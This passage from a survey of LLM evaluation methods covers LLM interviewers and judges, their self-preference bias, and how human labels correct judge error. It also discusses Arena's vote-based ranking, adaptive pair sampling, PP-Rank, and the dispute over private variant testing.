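Two further annotators labelled 100 cases, and agreement was fairly good (0.653 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters). The most common problems in GPT-4o's feedback were criticising things the model had got right, repeating the same hint, and insisting on the reference solution when another method would have worked. Insisting on the reference solution is unfair to models that solve problems in unusual ways.

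The check is valuable because it covers the interviewer's own behaviour, which the human ratings in KIEval did not. But its figures pool interviews with four models of different strength. An interviewer that gives faulty feedback 14% of the time overall might do so 5% of the time with one model and 25% with another. To detect this, raters need a sample of each model's interviews, with the model names hidden.

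Raters should also read whole interviews. If GPT-4o's feedback errors were independent, the share of interviews without a mistake would have fallen by about 9 points by the second turn and 18 by the third. It fell by only 1.6 and 4 points because the errors clustered in the same interviews. Ten turns from one interview therefore provide much less information than one turn from each of ten interviews, and treating those ten turns as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

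Repeating the same interview can also produce a different score. On maths problems, the standard deviation of a model's score over five runs rose from 3.6 points on the first attempt to 7.0 on the fifth. One run per model is too few to distinguish models only a few points apart.

### One model that writes, asks and grades

In JudgeAgent, GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol built the benchmarks, helped the reviewers check the answers, was one of two LLM judges of question quality and took the tests. It had the highest or joint highest score on six of the seven image benchmarks. It may be the strongest model tested, but it also had the advantage of answering questions whose answer keys came from its own reasoning. If it made the same mistake when it wrote an answer, checked it and took the test,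 the mistake would count as a correct answer.

The human review guards against this only partly, because the model helped the reviewers check the answer keys. They could have checked a random sample without the model's help to see whether they found more errors.

Another safeguard is to have several models write questions and to test every model on all of them. Zheng and colleagues did this for computer science with models from eight families. GPT models got 93.6% of their own family's questions right and 91.0% of the others'. Claude models did worse on their own family's questions (79.0%) than on the others' (88.1%). These gaps don't measure favouritism directly, because Claude may have written harder questions, and the tested models as a whole also scored lower on them than on most other families' questions. A fairer measure is how much better a family does on its own questions than other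 models do on those same questions.

Separating the interviewer from the judge helps as well. In KIEval, a second judge can grade the same conversations, so any difference in the scores must come from the judging. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus on the ARC-Challenge interviews:

| Candidate | GPT-4's score | Claude 3 Opus's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.1 | 96.4 |
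| Llama 2 7B | 74.4 | 91.0 |

The two judges, GPT-4 and Claude, ranked the candidates in the same order. But GPT-4, which has the same developer as GPT-3.5, put GPT-3.5 ahead of Llama 2 70B by 11 points, while Claude put it ahead by only 2. Either GPT-4 exaggerated the gap or Claude was too lenient to show it. Human ratings of those conversations could determine which happened.

### The final grade

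Scores from KIEval's GPT-4 evaluator had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores. Yu and colleagues measured this on 100 conversations sampled from seven models and five benchmarks. Three raters scored one round of each conversation from 1 to 4. With MT-Bench's grading prompt, the same GPT-4 model reached only 0.52, so KIEval's prompt and criteria were better suited to these conversations.

The judge may have been nearly as good as a person, but the published figures are not enough to be sure. The average kappa between two raters was 0.62. If their scores correlated at 0.75, which is plausible for that kappa, a fourth rater's scores would correlate at about 0.82 with the mean of the three raters.

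The study's own authors did the rating, and they scored only the candidates' answers, not whether GPT-4's questions were sound or equally hard. With about 14 conversations per model, the sample was too small to show whether the judge favoured a particular model.

An evaluation needs new human ratings when its grading criteria change, just as it does when its questions change. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a benchmark's questions and the models' answers, but has a language model write finer grading checklists as a tournament between the answers progresses. Its rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with rankings from a full set of pairwise LLM judgements. The tournament therefore approximates the full comparison well, but the reference rankings also come from an LLM judge. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reference ranking had a correlation of −0.57 with the ranking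 by correct answers, though the eight models' scores were so close that the ranking by correct answers may be mostly noise. Without human ratings, nobody can tell whether the judge found real differences in quality or only differences in style.

### What to do at each refresh

As shown earlier, a judge's old error rates may not apply to new questions, and corrections based on them can fail badly. At each refresh, the evaluators should take these steps:

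1. **Keep some anchor questions.** These stay secret and unchanged from one version to the next, and every model answers them.
2. **Audit the new questions.** Two people solve a random sample before any scores are published. Faulty questions are removed for all models, including those that answered them "correctly".
3. **Fix the versions.** The evaluators record the exact models and prompts that write, ask and grade. They also rerun the judge on stored answers from earlier rounds. If its verdicts on the same answers have changed, the judge has changed.
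4. **Label new answers.** Raters label a fresh random sample from every model, along with some old answers mixed in. The old ones show whether the raters have become stricter.
5. **Estimate the judge's errors again.** The analyst calculates the error rates for each model from the new labels and corrects the scores with them.

Anchor questions help evaluators tell whether a score fell because the test got harder or the model got weaker. If a model scores 70% on the anchors in both rounds but falls from 70% to 60% on the other questions, the new questions are probably harder. The anchors can also reveal leaks. Suppose models A and B both score 60% on the new questions, but A scores 70% on the anchors and B scores 80%. B may have seen some of the anchors, so the evaluators should replace them. B might instead be better at the topics the anchors cover, so the anchors should have the same mix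 of topics as the rest of the test.

Labelling 200 answers from each of six models every month takes 14,400 labels a year. Replacing only some of the questions requires fewer new labels. If a quarter of the questions change, about 150 of a model's 200 old labels still apply, provided that its answers, the judge and the raters' standards are the same. Labelling 50 answers to the new questions then restores roughly the original precision. A model added later needs a full set of 200 labels.

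### Do human checks and dynamic questions work better together?

In theory, they should. Take the two equally good models from the previous section, which both have a true pass rate of 60% but get 66% and 74% from the judge. Suppose the second has also memorized good answers to a tenth of the original test. The expected scores are:

| | Raw judge scores | Corrected with each model's human labels |
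|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 66% and 76% | 60% and 64% |
| New questions | 66% and 74% | 60% and 60% |

Only the combination gives both models the same score. But the example assumes that the new questions are sound and equally hard for both models, that the raters are right, and that the judge's error rates stay the same.

None of the experiments above tested all four combinations. Yu and colleagues had both contaminated models and human ratings, but their raters scored answers from seven ordinary models. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* also checked interviews with different models from the ones in its contamination test.

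A direct experiment would start with two models that experts consider equally good but that the judge scores differently. The researchers would train one of them on the original test. Both models would then answer the original and the new questions, and people would label all four sets of answers. With 200 labels per set, the corrected gap between the models would have a margin of error of about eight points, which is small enough to detect an advantage as large as the 17 points in the KIEval experiment. Detecting a four-point advantage like the one in the table would take well over a thousand labels per set.

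## Keeping a live model ranking fair with continuing human votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by human votes instead of a judge's scores. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors compare two unnamed models and may continue the conversation before voting that one is better, that the two tie or that both are bad. The site then reveals the models' names. By 22 November 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

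Visitors submit their own prompts, so the questions keep changing without a language model generating them. But the ranking can be unfair, because the operators decide which models to pair and how often, and developers decide which models to enter.

### From votes to scores

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier, because a plain win rate would reward a model for being matched with weak opponents. The probability that A beats B is σ(β_A − β_B), where each β is a model's strength and σ turns the difference into a probability. Arena uses the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 640 of 1,000 votes, σ(β_A − β_B) must be 0.64, so the difference in strength is ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.58. Arena multiplies strengths by about 174 to get its scores, which puts A 100 points ahead. If B beats a third model, C, by the same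 margin, C is 100 points below B. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has voted on that pair.

Human voters can have biases much like an LLM judge's. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into battles between two models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they were from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the formula, as it does for length and formatting.

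### How uncertain the top places are

A small gap between two models' scores means that voters prefer the higher-scoring one only slightly more often. On Arena's mathematics board of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,537 points, 7 more than the second-place model and 33 more than the fifteenth. Even if these scores were exact, Argon would win only 51% of votes against the second model and 55% against the fifteenth. Measuring one pair's win rate to within a percentage point takes about 9,600 votes on that pair. The whole board had 726,401 votes for 410 models, too few to measure every pair that precisely.

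Arena therefore publishes a rank spread with each score. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

In October 2026, the top model on the mathematics board had possible ranks from 1 to 29, and the top five models had 27 possible ranks on average (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*). The overall text board has more than ten times as many votes, and its top ranks are clearer. In November, its leader had a margin of error of 10 points and possible ranks from 1 to 3.

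Arena's rule is conservative for comparing just two models. Suppose their scores are 15 points apart, each with a margin of error of 10 points, and the errors are independent. The margin of error for the difference is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points, so the gap is statistically significant, but Arena counts the models as tied because their intervals overlap. Still, a spread of 1 to 29 gives little support to the claim that the October leader was the best model at mathematics.

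### Why the choice of pairs matters

Pairing models at random wastes votes on comparisons with an obvious winner. Platforms therefore choose pairs adaptively, using earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. They may favour close comparisons or new models, and may show strong models more often to keep visitors happy. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, includes a method for choosing pairs efficiently. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), the developers reported that adaptive choice cut the number of comparisons needed by 54%.

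If voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, showing one pair more often would only make its result more precise. Real preferences are messier, because one model may be better at code and another at conversation. Suppose A beats B in 55% of votes and B beats C in 80%. The formula would then expect A to beat C 83% of the time, but A actually wins only 60%. No three strengths fit all these results, and the best compromise depends on how often each pair appears:

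| Share of battles (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Leader |
|---|---|
| One third each | B, by 25 points |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | A, by 25 points |

Voters' preferences are the same in both rows, and collecting more votes would not remove the contradiction.

The remedy is to divide each vote by the chance that the platform would show that pair at that moment. In the second row, each A–B vote gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and every other vote gets 1/0.1 = 10. All three pairs then have equal influence, and B leads by 25 points again. The ranking now always measures how well a model does against the whole field, however the platform chooses pairs. B's lead doesn't prove that it is the better model, since A wins when the two are compared directly. The weighting also adds noise, because a few votes on a rarely shown pair can move the scores a lot.

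Sargent and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with ten models and 10,000 votes. They calculated intervals that should contain the true gap between two models 90% of the time, then looked at the pair with the worst result. When the platform mostly paired the current top five, the intervals for that pair contained the true gap in 40% of runs without weighting and 88% with it. Under a rule resembling Arena's in 2025, which favoured leading models, they contained it in 72% of runs without weighting and 88% with it.

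In July 2025, Arena adopted an improved weighting scheme that gives battles less weight the more often they appear. This widened its confidence intervals, and more models tied.

### PP-Rank

Sargent and colleagues' own method, PP-Rank, uses an LLM judge to recover some of the lost precision. It works as follows:

1. The platform collects votes and records the chance with which it chose each pair.
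2. The judge predicts how people would vote, both on the prompts with votes and on a large pool of prompts without any.
3. The predictions on the unrated prompts provide a first estimate. The differences between votes and predictions on the rated prompts correct it, with each difference divided by the chance of showing that pair.
4. A separate weight for each pair of models determines how much the judge's predictions count.

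For one pair's win rate, this is essentially the PPI++ estimate described earlier, corrected for the unequal chances of showing each pair. PP-Rank fits the Bradley–Terry scores of all models in the same way. Because each pair has its own weight, the method can leave out the judge's predictions on pairs where they are useless and still use them on others. With enough data, adding the judge never makes the scores less precise overall.

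For the main experiment, Sargent and colleagues used a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, with answers from ten models and scores from ten LLM judges, which they averaged. Each run had 10,000 votes and 30,000 unrated prompts. The comparison below is with votes alone, weighted in the same way:

| | Votes alone | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
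| Average width of the intervals | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Runs with all ten models in the right order | 28.6% | 35.7% |

The error falls by about as much as it would with 55% more votes. Another test measured how often the data were strong enough to establish which model was best. This happened in 38% of runs with random pairing, 52% when pairs were chosen to answer that question, and 74% when the judge's help was added as well.

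These experiments replaced human voters with a reward model trained to predict human preferences. It chose the answer it scored higher, or declared a tie when the scores were close. It always gives the same verdict on the same two answers, whereas people often disagree, so the judge would probably help less with real voters. The main experiment also used a single weight for all pairs, so it doesn't show how much the separate weights add.

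### How much money a judge can save

A platform can use the extra precision to run expensive models less often. Sargent and colleagues simulated four models costing between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). The platform preferred to show the two cheapest, but had to show every pair at random some of the time to keep the scores precise. A better judge allowed it to do this less often:

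| Correlation between the judge's predictions and the true win probabilities | Saving |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The largest saving, about 53%, requires a judge that predicts the exact probability of every vote. A fairly good judge saves much less. All the rows use the same 5,000 votes, so the platform saves on running models but not on human effort.

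The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the judge, which made predictions on ten unrated prompts for every vote. If the platform doesn't already have the models' answers to those prompts, generating them could cost more than the method saves.

### Why some human votes must continue

Sargent and colleagues also proved a limit on replacing voters. It applies when people's votes on a pair are partly unpredictable and the platform lets the chance of showing that pair shrink towards zero. No estimator of the pair's win rate, even one that uses an imperfect judge, can then be both stable under small changes in voters' behaviour and improve at the usual rate, at which four times as many votes on the platform halve the error.

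If a pair of models always has a 1% chance of appearing, it gets 10,000 of the platform's first million votes, and the standard error of its win rate is about 0.5 percentage points. After four million votes, the standard error halves to 0.25 points. Suppose instead that the chance keeps falling, as one divided by the square root of the number of votes so far. The pair then gets only about 2,000 of the first million votes and 4,000 of the first four million, so the standard error falls from 1.1 points to just 0.8. The judge can't make up for the missing votes, because only votes on that pair can show how wrong the judge is about it.

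The theorem sets no minimum number of votes, though progress may be slower with very few. A platform with a good judge can keep its random sampling rate low, but it can't stop asking people about a pair and expect the judge to keep the ranking accurate. A judge that predicted every vote would make voters unnecessary, but two people often vote differently on the same answers.

In practice, platforms have other reasons to keep collecting votes. Each new model creates pairs that nobody has voted on. PP-Rank also assumes that voters' preferences stay the same, and Sargent and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters' standards have risen.

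### The charge of unequal treatment

Good statistics can't make a ranking fair if some developers get more chances than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of allowing this. They examined two million battles involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which a developer could enter several unreleased variants under code names, see their scores and publish only the best. They counted 27 such variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025.

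Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are equally good, because the top scorer was usually lucky. The researchers demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

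Estimates of how much luck adds to a score from testing multiple variants differ widely. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in the summary of their simulations, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. Arena objected that the size of the effect depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

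Luck alone could plausibly produce the lower figure. If 50 equally good variants each have a margin of error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 11 points too good on average. A larger gain requires variants that really differ in how much voters like them. Arena approves of developers finding and releasing their best model this way, but the variant its voters prefer may lead partly because they like its style.

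Llama 4 Maverick illustrated the risk in April 2025. Meta had entered a version that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also added the publicly released version to the site.

Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal sampling. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. With proper weighting, unequal sampling need not bias the scores, but it still makes some more precise than others.

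A developer whose models appear often also gets more of the visitors' prompts, which it can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much the training would help with human voters. A model can't memorise answers to fresh prompts, but its developer can still train it on the kinds of request that Arena's visitors make.

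Arena denied favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. This policy still favours large companies, because they have more variants to test.

### The rules now

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, sets out the current rules. They meet only some of the critics' demands:

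| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Developers receive the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with more battles for new or leading ones |
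| List every retired model | A public list exists |

Other rules are stricter than before. A developer that wants a score for a model shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. At least 20% of battles must be between publicly available models. If a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, the model's score is marked "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. In 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* required a similar mark only when more than ten variants had been tested in parallel.

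New votes remove the effect of luck faster if Arena drops the old votes than if it keeps them. Suppose luck added 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes. After another 3,000 votes, about 5.5 of those points remain if Arena pools all the votes, and none on average if it drops the old ones. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The rules don't specify how many new votes are enough or require Arena to drop the old ones.

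They also allow Arena to share conversations with the developers of unreleased models. A company that tests many variants can therefore still collect more examples of voters' questions than a company that enters only one.
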